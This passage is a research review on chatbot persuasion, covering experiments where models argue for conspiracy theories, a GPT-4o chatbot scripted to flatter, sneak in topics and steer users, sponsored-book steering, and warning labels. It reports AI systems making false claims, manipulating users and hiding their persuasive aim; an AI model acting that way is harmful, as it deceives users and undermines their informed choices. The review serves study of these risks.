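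Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI could also raise belief in conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, then talked with a chatbot that argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows how belief changed on a 0–100 scale and what share of the chatbot's claims were false when it argued for the theory.

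| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Without an instruction to be accurate, these models raised belief about as readily as they lowered it, but arguing against a theory produced more very large changes. With the first version of GPT-4o, 16% of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory, while 7% moved that far toward it. GPT-5.2 was an exception. It usually argued against the theory even when the researchers told it to argue in favour, and belief fell by 14 points.

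People could not rely on their impression of the chatbot to protect them. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against, and as containing more new information. They also found the chatbot more collaborative when it supported the theory, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed. They rated it about equally unbiased whether it argued for or against the theory. Costello and colleagues argue that people respond to claims that look like facts because they cannot check them during a conversation.

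Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. This was partly because it failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it as it presented the facts. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's.

Like the imaginary chatbot arguing for a rent cap, it seems to have relied largely on true but selective statements, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. Similarly, a chatbot in the American election experiment told a voter that Trump had promised to protect Social Security and Medicare, which fact-checking would confirm, but left out his earlier openness to cuts.

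Corrections did work. After the first experiment, people had a second conversation in which they learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the experiment. This is encouraging for people who later see a correction, but someone has to know which claims were false and tell them.

People were also more careful about what they would share than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a mock social media post before and after the chat and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued in favour, the proportion rose by less than 9 points, which could be chance, even though belief rose by more than 20 points. Some media lessons encourage caution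 about sharing doubtful stories, but this caution may do little to stop people from believing them.

### What resistance looks like

Average results hide the people who are not persuaded. Brown and colleagues (2026) read the transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiment to find out how participants had resisted. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) describes some of their findings, including that resistance was especially important among those most invested in a theory.

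Some participants attacked the chatbot's judgement instead of its evidence, treating it as a gullible person who believed whatever it had read. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another refused to accept official government sources as proof of transparency.

In some ways, the participants did what media literacy training recommends when they asked where the information came from and whether the source deserved trust. But the chatbot was trying to correct conspiracy theories, so their distrust protected beliefs that were probably false. An experiment that measured only resistance to persuasion would count these participants as successes.

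The transcripts also suggest that resistance to persuasion depends on what people think a chatbot is. Wardle and colleagues point out that one user may see it as an expert that has read everything and another as a company's script. In most experiments, researchers do not ask participants about this in advance, so they may attribute an effect to the quality of an argument when it is partly due to trust in the chatbot.

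### Outside a study

Chatbots may well change minds less in everyday life than in these studies. Most participants were paid, and they gave the chatbot their attention for several minutes. Vargiu and Nai note that voters outside a study hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. Wardle and colleagues add that measuring attitudes just before and after a chat captures only a short-term reaction, but persuasion can also involve behaviour and happen over a long time.

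Paid participants might also change their ratings because they guess what the researchers hope to find. Costello and colleagues doubt that this explains their results. If people had only been trying to please the researchers, those who reported a stronger belief in a conspiracy theory should also have reported being much more willing to post about it.

Getting people to start a political conversation with a chatbot is a bigger obstacle. In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, an advertisement on Meta's platforms offered people $1 to chat. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (fewer than 1 in 100) sent at least two messages.

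Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. However, this comparison favours the chatbot because it assumes that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the experiment, but that an advertisement would have only 1% of its experimental effect. The typical expert they consulted put the figure for advertisements at 14%. At 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot.

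These obstacles matter most to a campaign that has to find its own audience. Many people already ask chatbots for information and advice, and Chen, Kalla and Le warn that someone who gained control of a chatbot could use that reliance to persuade people on a large scale. A company that secretly instructed its popular assistant to favour one side would already have an audience, although its users might spend less time on politics than the people in these experiments did.

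## Do people who spot falsehoods resist chatbots better?

If spotting fakes were one general ability, people who were good at spotting one kind would tend to be good at spotting others. In *Framing digital inauthenticity*, Sarno, Solorio and colleagues (2026) gave the same participants two kinds of task. In one, participants sorted genuine emails and text messages from phishing, which impersonates a person or organisation to get money or passwords. In the other, they sorted photographs of faces from AI-generated ones.

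Participants did worse with the faces than with the phishing emails and took more risks in classifying the faces. But the best judges of phishing could still have been the best judges of faces, even if everyone found faces harder. People with better risk literacy (an understanding of probabilities and risks) and more cognitive reflection (the habit of questioning a tempting first answer) seemed to be better at identifying synthetic faces. Reflective people also tend to judge headlines better, so careful thinking may contribute to both skills, although intelligence made almost no difference on the AI Face Test. Sarno and colleagues suggest that any shared weakness may depend on how similar the content is, for instance whether both fakes contain text. A chatbot's reply is more like a phishing email than a portrait, since the reply and the email are both text that tries to get the reader to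 do something. But nobody in Sarno and colleagues' study talked with a chatbot, and participants knew they were looking for fakes.

*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who are better at spotting synthetic faces are also better at spotting synthetic voices. In the study, 172 adults aged 18 to 30 judged 40 faces and 40 voices, half of them synthetic. They got 65% of the faces and 54% of the voices right. Scores on one task explained only about 2% of the variation in scores on the other (a correlation of about .15), and this relationship could be due to chance (p = .053).

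That paper's title overstates the evidence. Most people were close to guessing on the voices, and with only 20 real and 20 cloned voices each, chance alone would give their d′ scores a standard deviation of about 0.4, compared with the actual 0.45. Most of the differences between people on the voice task were therefore noise, which would hide much of any real connection with the face task. But people who felt sure about faces also tended to feel sure about voices (a correlation of about .8), even though their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right about a voice.

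### The AI Watchdog experiment

*AI Watchdog* is the experiment that comes closest to testing whether news skills protect people from chatbots. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested a program that monitors a conversation with a chatbot, using 150 Americans aged 18 to 81. A separate language model checks each of the chatbot's replies for manipulation, and an animated dog beside the chat barks when the model detects any.

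Everyone planned a week in Paris with a GPT-4o chatbot over 15 turns, then spent 13 turns researching the pros and cons of social media for a work presentation. The chatbot helped on most turns, but the researchers had instructed it to manipulate the user on five turns in each task, in a different way each time. The user then either chose between two named options or accepted or declined a suggestion. Users could also flag any reply they thought was manipulative. The table shows how often people flagged each kind of manipulation and how often they went along with it.

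| Manipulation | What the chatbot did | Flagged | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Complimented the user's taste or instincts, then made a suggestion | 4% | 77% |
| Anthropomorphism | Claimed to have a human memory or sensation | 14% | 73% |
| Sneaking | Slipped in a topic that the user had not raised | 2% | 68% |
| Harmful generation | Encouraged something risky, such as putting clients' names in the presentation | 2% | 60% |
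| Brand bias | Described one option warmly and the other in one flat sentence | About 7% | 29% |

The flagging figure for brand bias is an estimate from the overall average. Two of the researchers read a sample of the replies without knowing which the script had marked for manipulation. Each found manipulation in 45 of the 51 scripted replies, so the chatbot usually followed its instructions.

The contrast in the top row doesn't show that flattery persuaded 77% of people. Some of them would have accepted the same suggestion without the compliment, and the experiment had no group that received it that way. People follow a lot of chatbot advice in any case. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a trial with 6,474 participants in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after a single conversation. The choice between two hotels is better evidence of harm because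 half of the people who had no help from the dog chose the hotel that the chatbot praised, even though it was clearly worse.

### Briefings and alerts

The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 30. One group had no protection. Before starting, two groups read a briefing that defined the five kinds of manipulation, and one of these also had to write an example of a manipulative message. The other two groups had no briefing, but the dog barked during the chat, named the suspected manipulation and asked a question to make the user reflect. One of these groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to type a reply before continuing.

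| Group | Manipulative replies flagged | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alerts that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alerts that required a reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Across all groups, 80% of participants flagged nothing. The differences in flagging between groups could be due to chance (p = .059). Participants could have noticed manipulation without bothering to flag it, and in the groups with alerts, the dog had often pointed it out already. However, participants' later ratings of how much manipulation the conversations had contained did not differ reliably between groups either.

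Only the alerts that users could dismiss reduced compliance significantly, from 71.7% to 53.7%. The share of people who chose the worse hotel fell from 50% to 13%. The briefings may also have reduced compliance. Both briefing groups complied about 12 points less than the unprotected group, though these differences narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = .073). Compliance was about 6 points lower with the dismissible alerts than with the briefings, but chance could easily produce a gap that size in groups of 30.

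Requiring a reply did not help, although Poonsiriwong and colleagues had predicted that this version would work best. They suggest that writing may have distracted people from the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention. The group that had to reply complied with brand bias more often than any other group, and the researchers say some people may have talked themselves into the choice.

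The alerts were also frequent. In the group with dismissible alerts, each person received about 13 over 28 replies, including about 4 on turns with no scripted manipulation. The researchers who read the sample found manipulation in only 2% of unscripted turns, so nearly a third of the alerts were probably false alarms. With warnings on almost half of the replies, people may have become reluctant to accept any suggestion, and the compliance rate cannot rule this out.

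### News skill, flagging and compliance

After the chats, participants answered questions about their trust in AI and took the MIST, the 20-headline test of telling real news from false. On average, they judged about 16 headlines correctly (81%), two more than the US average. The table shows how MIST scores and trust in AI related to what participants had done in the chats.

| | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
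|---|---|---|
| MIST score and flagging | .19 | .03 to .34 |
| MIST score and compliance | −.07 | −.23 to .09 |
| Trust in AI and compliance | .22 | .06 to .37 |
| Trust in AI and rating of how much manipulation occurred | −.33 | −.47 to −.18 |

The intervals are not in the paper, but they follow from each correlation r and the number of people n. Because correlations cannot go beyond −1 or 1, the usual method first converts r to a scale without limits:

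z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For r = −.07 and n = 150, z is −0.070 and its standard error is 0.082. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives −0.232 and 0.092, which convert back to correlations of −.23 and .09.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues take these results as a sign that recognising manipulation is distinct from resisting it. They may be right, but the interval for compliance includes −.19, so news skill could reduce compliance as strongly as it increases flagging. A larger study would be needed to distinguish these possibilities.

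The interval suggests that any protection is modest. The best estimate, −.07, implies that a person who got about three more headlines right would comply 1 or 2 percentage points less often. At the most favourable end of the interval, the difference would be about 5 points, compared with the 18-point reduction from the dismissible alerts.

Both measures of behaviour were also crude. The compliance score came from ten decisions per person, and short measures tend to weaken correlations. The link with flagging depends on the 30 people who flagged anything, and it might reflect conscientiousness, which could lead people both to click the flag and to take more care over the headlines.

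A more basic problem is that these conversations contained little for a good judge of news to catch. A compliment followed by a restaurant suggestion contains no false claim about the world, and neither does a lopsided description of two hotels. The chatbot's invented memories were false, and people flagged those replies most often. A fairer test of news skill would use a chatbot that misstates facts about current events. This experiment is a better test of whether that skill extends to flattery and steering, and it seems to extend very little.

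### Shoppers who noticed the steering

If recognising manipulation protected people, those who noticed it should escape its influence. Two shopping experiments that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite bear on this.

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), participants made a hypothetical choice between two products. A shopping assistant based on GPT-4 asked about their preferences and subtly promoted one of the products, without lying. The researchers varied which product it promoted. Switching the promoted product would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants. For example, 68% might choose a product when the assistant promoted it and 32% when the assistant promoted the other one.

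When asked afterwards, 61% of participants said they had noticed the steering. It still significantly affected their choices, although the effect was stronger among the 39% who had not noticed. Noticing may therefore give some protection, but this comparison cannot prove it, because people were not randomly assigned to notice. Someone who already preferred the other product might be both more likely to notice the assistant's enthusiasm and harder to persuade. Noticing also gives people no reason to reject a product that seems good, just as a customer who knows a salesperson is pushing a coat may still buy it because it fits.

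*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, believing they would receive it. The researchers had secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others on average. Among participants who used a search page that put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. The figure was 26.8% with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

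Only 22.3% of the people who talked with the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, though about 80% of the books they named as promoted really were sponsored. Many people missed the steering, but the experiment's published figures do not show whether those who noticed it resisted. Because about 78% of participants noticed nothing, the rate of choosing sponsored books could have been 61.2% even if everyone who noticed had refused them.

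The researchers warned another group about the promotion from the start and labeled the sponsored books, but 55.5% of that group still chose one. This is better evidence that awareness is not enough to protect people, because the researchers assigned the warning at random.

The chatbot's methods help explain why being good at spotting falsehoods might not have protected shoppers. Salvi and colleagues found that it rarely made things up about the books, and outright fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. The strategies most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the alternatives and describing them briefly and flatly. To detect this, a shopper would have had to notice a lack of enthusiasm about books they had never heard of.

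The researchers also asked participants not to search the web for more information about the books. This kept outside information from affecting the comparison, but it ruled out anything like lateral reading, so people who normally read reviews before buying could not benefit from doing so. *AI Watchdog* let people look up the hotels, but it does not report how many did.

### Age and misleading explanations

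Younger adults are better at spotting synthetic portraits, while older adults are better at judging headlines. Comparing how people of different ages respond to AI arguments could show whether resisting a chatbot resembles either skill.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were correct and 30 were wrong, but all the explanations were plausible. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. The gap between their trust in correct and wrong answers measures their discernment.

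The youngest participants, aged 18 to 24, trusted wrong answers only 0.14 points less than correct ones. The gap was about 0.6 points among those aged 45 to 64 and 1.07 among those aged 65 or over. Older people also judge news headlines better, probably partly because they rely more on what they already know. Fan and colleagues found that their older participants relied more on prior knowledge too.

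The size of the age difference is uncertain. The oldest group was small, and the researchers recruited from a university as well as an online work platform, so many of the youngest participants were probably students. In the analysis by age, they also treated roughly 8,000 ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

The study's clearest finding is that participants told correct answers from wrong ones better when they said they had relied on their own knowledge. In those cases, they rated wrong answers 4.47 on average and correct ones 5.76. When they said they had relied on the explanation, the averages were nearly the same, at 4.53 and 4.59. People trusted wrong answers much less than correct ones on easy questions, but slightly more on hard questions. Someone who judges political headlines well because they follow politics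 may therefore have no advantage when a chatbot misleads them about medicine.

The wrong answers that kept the most trust often cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattering and emotional explanations generally kept less. Participants were therefore already wary of the flattery and emotional appeals that many lessons on manipulation warn about, but less wary of a style that looks like good evidence.

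### Age and counterarguments

Participants in that study rated single explanations. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to conversation, in which an AI argued against what each person had just said. They tested 56 Japanese students aged 19 to 28 and 74 adults aged 65 to 83 on two moral dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it.

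Participants judged whether sacrificing one person was appropriate. They then watched a video of ChatGPT writing a case for the opposite view, read that case aloud and judged again. The table shows how many changed sides.

| | Aged 19 to 28 | Aged 65 to 83 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch dilemma | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge dilemma | 32% | 41% |

Across both dilemmas, older adults changed sides about 12 percentage points more often than the students, though this could be due to chance (p = .08). On the six-point rating scale, they moved significantly further than the students in the switch dilemma but not in the footbridge dilemma. Older adults who changed sides in the footbridge dilemma scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who did not. The researchers found no such pattern in the switch dilemma or among the students.

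Changing sides on these dilemmas is not a mistake, because they have no correct answer. The result therefore differs from the age pattern for synthetic portraits, in which older people do worse. An older person who reconsiders after hearing a good argument may be reasoning well. Tamura and colleagues also had no group that heard the same arguments from a human, and no group that judged twice without hearing any argument. Of the students, 84% had used a language model before, compared with 12% of the older adults. Prior use did not predict who changed sides, but with so few experienced older adults, the study could not separate the effect of age from that of unfamiliarity.

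The evidence from live conversations is less clear. In the Italian study of weekly chats, age was not a key predictor of self-reported opinion change. Differences in starting views also complicate comparisons between age groups. In the large British political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who had disagreed with the chatbot's position beforehand moved much further than average. People who already agree have less room to move. Young and old people often start with different political views, so a chatbot that argues for one position could shift one age group more even if that group is no less able to resist.

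The age pattern for AI persuasion therefore differs from those for images and news. Older adults were better at distrusting wrong answers, as they are with false headlines, but they changed their views at least as much as younger adults when an AI challenged a moral judgement. These results don't contradict each other, because the first is about telling right answers from wrong ones and the second is about any change of mind. An experiment in which a chatbot argued for both true and false claims with people of all ages could show whether older adults are still better at distrusting false claims when the AI can respond to their objections.

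### Education and trust in AI

In the pooled American experiments, education was not reliably linked to how well people judged headlines, but it did seem to matter for misleading explanations. In the study by Fan and colleagues, people with a bachelor's or master's degree trusted wrong answers almost 0.6 points less than correct ones, compared with 0.19 points less among people with less formal education. The age difference may partly explain this, because many people aged 18 to 24 have not yet finished a degree. The questions also came from a test of academic knowledge, which would favour graduates more than a conversation about shopping or a family problem would.

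Studies conflict on whether trust in AI makes people easier to persuade. People who trusted AI more also complied more in *AI Watchdog*, and trust was the main predictor of self-reported opinion change in the Italian study. However, Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured trust after the chats, so enjoying the conversation may have led people both to accept more suggestions and to report more trust.

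Fan and colleagues asked participants about trust beforehand. They describe people with high initial trust as especially vulnerable because this group gave wrong answers a fairly high average rating of 4.61. But the group gave correct answers 5.78, and this 1.17-point gap was larger than the gap in any age group. Although these participants leaned toward trusting everything, they were also good at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

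In the moral dilemmas, general trust in AI did not predict who changed their answer after reading the AI's argument. People who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to change their answer, and in the switch dilemma, so were people who had felt less confident. The older adults changed their answers more than the students in the switch dilemma, but they had been more confident at the start, so a lack of confidence is unlikely to explain the difference.

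## Labels and warnings about a chatbot's purpose

In most experiments on steering, people had to work out for themselves that a chatbot was trying to influence them, and many never did. A notice before the conversation can tell them. Some notices only identify the chatbot as an AI, while others explain that someone may have instructed it to persuade.

Psychologists studied such notices long before chatbots could generate arguments. In 1994, Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model, according to which people reinterpret an attempt to influence them once they recognise the tactic behind it. For example, a shopper may enjoy a salesperson's compliment about a coat, then see it as a sales pitch after learning that the salesperson earns commission.

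Research on forewarning studies how people respond when they learn in advance of an attempt to persuade them. In 1977, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo connected forewarning with counterarguing, in which a person who expects a persuasive message starts looking for objections to it. Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn combined the research in two meta-analyses in 2003. A forewarning resembles the threat in McGuire's inoculation method, but it doesn't include practice in refuting a weak argument, so it relies on objections that people can already think of.

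This theory implies that a notice will help only if it reveals an intention people did not already know about, and an AI label contains no information about intentions.

### Labels that identify an AI

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide chatbots to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, according to the European Commission's *Article 50*. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* advises reading the exception for obvious cases narrowly, and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission expects the notice to help people decide how far to trust what they read, but Article 50 does not require a company to reveal what it has instructed the chatbot to achieve.

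Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested both kinds of disclosure in the week before the rule took effect. They had 1,500 UK adults each talk with a chatbot about one of 60 policy issues. They chose issues on which people's views had shifted a lot in the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. They also reused the most effective instruction from those experiments, which tells the model to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it is trying to persuade. The chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adapt to the notice.

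| Notice | What participants saw | Change in support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | An ordinary chat window | +12.6 points |
| AI label | A card and a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI | +13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | The same card with the chatbot's aim and instructions added, and a banner about its aim | +6.3 points |

The AI label made almost no difference. After adjustment for people's starting views, the first two groups differed by 0.06 points. A small study can miss a real effect, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance to test whether they could rule out an effect of 3.7 points or more in either direction. The 90% confidence interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08, which ruled out an effect that large.

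They suggest that the label told people what they already knew. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. Of the participants who did see the label, 97.8% recalled it, so few had overlooked it.

That can't be the whole explanation, because labels also do little when they tell people something new. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. Only 31% of readers without a label thought an AI was the author, compared with 94.6% of those who saw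 the AI label. Yet the messages shifted support by 9.74 points on average, and the difference between these two groups was only 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

Someone who could recognise AI writing perfectly would learn the same thing these readers learned from the label, and knowing it did not measurably protect them.

Older readers may have been an exception, as they responded less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. But this was one of several subgroup tests, and it does not show that the AI label weakened the message compared with no label.

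Boissin and colleagues found that introducing a chatbot as an AI or as an "expert" made no significant difference to how much it changed people's beliefs. GPT-4o argued with 955 participants against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that each of them held. Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. The word "expert" may not have made everyone picture a human, but 45% of that group later described one, while 21% suspected an AI. Boissin cautioned in an interview (Dolan, 2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*) that the result does not mean the source never matters.

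The partner's supposed identity did matter in a later study on COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Ballot and colleagues had 554 people talk with Claude Sonnet 4 about a theory they believed or an unrelated topic. Belief fell by about 7 points when people thought they were debating an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were debating a person, such as a trainee journalist. Participants also considered the supposed person more neutral. However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and acknowledge that the rest may have been the easiest to influence.

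AI labels may therefore be more useful where people would otherwise mistake a machine for a person, such as when an automated account starts a conversation on social media. They are less useful in an ordinary chatbot app.

Much of the earlier research asked people to rate a message or its source, which can make labels look more powerful than they are. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one study in which people rated a source as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a similar result when they told 24 people that a chatbot could read their heart rate and pupil size. People then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved toward its position about as much as before. The study was small, and the announcement always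 came halfway through the session, so tiredness could also have lowered the ratings.

### Revealing the instructions

The third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw a card that read, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The card also named the policy the chatbot would promote, quoted part of the chatbot's instructions, and explained that the chatbot had been told not to mention its goal. Participants had to keep the card on screen for at least 10 seconds.

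This information reduced the change in support by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The cards were otherwise identical, so the added information must have caused the difference. The experiment cannot show whether the aim, the method or the instruction to hide the aim mattered most.

Some participants missed or forgot the card. Of those shown it, 79.1% later recalled the disclosure, as did 1.4% of those shown only the AI label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used that gap to estimate the card's effect on people who remembered it because they had seen it. They divided the 6.7-point difference in this analysis by the 0.777 difference in recall, which gives 8.6 points. The calculation assumes that the card had no effect on people who did not recall it.

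Participants responded much as forewarning research predicts. On seven-point scales, those who had seen the instructions scored 0.71 points higher on awareness of persuasion and 0.49 points higher on counterarguing than those who had seen only the label. They also found the conversation more manipulative but were not significantly angrier. The question about counterarguing came after the final attitude rating, so some people may have noticed that their opinion had hardly changed and concluded that they must have argued back.

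The transcripts provide some independent evidence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr searched participants' messages for phrases of disagreement such as "not convinced" and "I doubt". They found at least one in the messages of 15.5% of those who had seen the instructions, compared with 7.5% of those who had seen only the label and 7.1% of those who had seen neither. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that people were equally persuaded and simply reported less change to avoid looking gullible.

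People who had seen the instructions did not cut the conversation short, writing 3.4 messages on average compared with 3.0 in the group without a notice. But everyone had to complete two rounds to continue the survey. Outside a study, some people would close the chat as soon as they read such a notice. They would avoid the chatbot's influence but also miss any useful information it offered.

### A general warning about chatbots

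Users can't read a chatbot's instructions unless someone reveals them. Orchinik and Rand (2026) therefore tested a warning that could apply to any chatbot in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. It explained that language models can sound confident while being wrong or one-sided, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. A second version, used only in Study 2, also told users which side the chatbot would argue for.

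The two studies included 3,208 Americans. In Study 1, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The outcome combined four opinion ratings with a choice between two organisations to receive a $100 donation. In Study 2, they discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbots argued against each person's initial view, or in a random direction if that view was near the middle of the scale.

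| | Participants in the study | Reduction in attitude change | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, general warning | 1,992 | 1.81 points | 0.74 to 2.89 | .001 |
| Study 2, general warning | 1,216 | 3.23 points | −0.04 to 6.51 | .053 |
| Study 2, warning with the chatbot's aim | 1,216 | 3.50 points | 0.06 to 6.93 | .046 |

Study 2 alone leaves some doubt about whether the general warning had an effect, because the interval just includes zero. Its estimate is larger than Study 1's but much less precise, so Study 1 provides the firmer evidence, though it covered only one topic.

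Telling people the chatbot's aim added little to the effect of the general warning. If that holds more widely, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card might have worked without quoting any instructions. But the comparison is too imprecise to rule out an extra benefit of 2 or 3 points.

Orchinik and Rand report that warnings reduced attitude change by about half, with a combined estimate of 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). They also report that warnings reduced it by 2.06 points on average, which is only 24% of the 8.42 points that people moved without a warning.

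The figures differ because Orchinik and Rand calculated a separate percentage for each topic or style of argument, using the change among unwarned people for that topic or style as the baseline. They then pooled the 32 percentages. This can double the result, as an example with two invented topics shows.

| | Change without a warning | Change with a warning | Reduction in points | Reduction in percent |
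|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Topic B | 14 | 12 | 2 | 14% |
| Average of the two topics | 8.5 | 6.5 | 2 | 40% |

The two percentages average 40%, but 2 points is 24% of 8.5. Topic A raises the average percentage because its small fall is a large share of its small change. The real analysis also gave more weight to more precise estimates, and the weights differ between points and percentages.

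Which figure is more useful depends on whether warnings remove a fixed share of the effect or a fixed amount. An 8-point shift would shrink to about 4 points in the first case and about 6 in the second. The data are too sparse to tell which is right. Study 2 divided 1,216 people among 15 topics and three conditions, leaving about 27 people for each topic in each condition, so the percentage for any one topic is very rough.

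The reported percentage reduction also depends on a baseline that includes more than persuasion. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time, and these chatbots usually pushed people in that direction. This drift should affect warned and unwarned people equally, so the comparison between them is still valid. But a warning can reduce only the change that the chatbot caused, so if drift inflated the baseline, the warning would have reduced persuasion by a larger percentage than reported.

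Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that a warning reduced persuasion by about half, but in their study that was almost 7 points. They had deliberately chosen issues on which people were easy to persuade, so there was more persuasion for a warning to reduce.

### Warnings that made little difference

Warnings have worked less well outside political conversations. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, many shoppers seem not to have connected the "Sponsored" labels with the chatbot's behaviour. When the researchers asked which books the chatbot had favoured, accuracy was only 35% in the group with the warning and labels.

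After the experiment, Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and let people reconsider whether to keep their book or take $1. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, whether or not people had been warned earlier. If the warning had already led shoppers to take the promotion into account, learning which books were sponsored should have affected them less than it affected unwarned shoppers.

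A person discussing politics often has an opinion to defend and some objections ready. Someone choosing among thousands of unfamiliar books has neither.

Warnings also failed when the AI influenced people without making an argument. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an AI suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Their opinions moved toward the AI's position, and the paper reports that most participants were unaware of the bias and its influence. Warnings before or after the task did not reduce the shift. Counterarguing may be of little use here because the suggestions become part of people's own writing, so they have no opponent to argue against.

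### Do warnings also weaken accurate persuasion?

A warning should reduce the influence of misleading claims more than that of accurate ones, if it is judged by the standard that Guay and colleagues set for misinformation lessons. Neither Rauchfleisch and Jungherr nor Orchinik and Rand compared an accurate chatbot with a misleading one. Their results therefore show more resistance to persuasion, but cannot show whether people became better at telling accurate claims from misleading ones.

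Warnings may also weaken persuasion based on accurate claims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an automated system to check the 12,681 factual claims their chatbot made, and 95.7% scored as more accurate than not. The disclosure therefore halved the effect of conversations whose factual claims were mostly accurate.

This is not necessarily a fault, because a chatbot told to promote a policy will tend to leave out the evidence against it, and a user who learns this has good reason to give its case less weight. Whether a shift of 6.3 points was more reasonable than one of 12.6 depends on what people would have thought after a balanced account, which the experiment did not include.

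A different experiment shows more clearly that warnings can also weaken a chatbot's corrections. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about one of their economic beliefs that conflicted with the consensus among academic economists, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue for the consensus view without deceiving anyone. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political side they opposed. The strongest version of this warning, which also described the political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, weakened the correction by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%).

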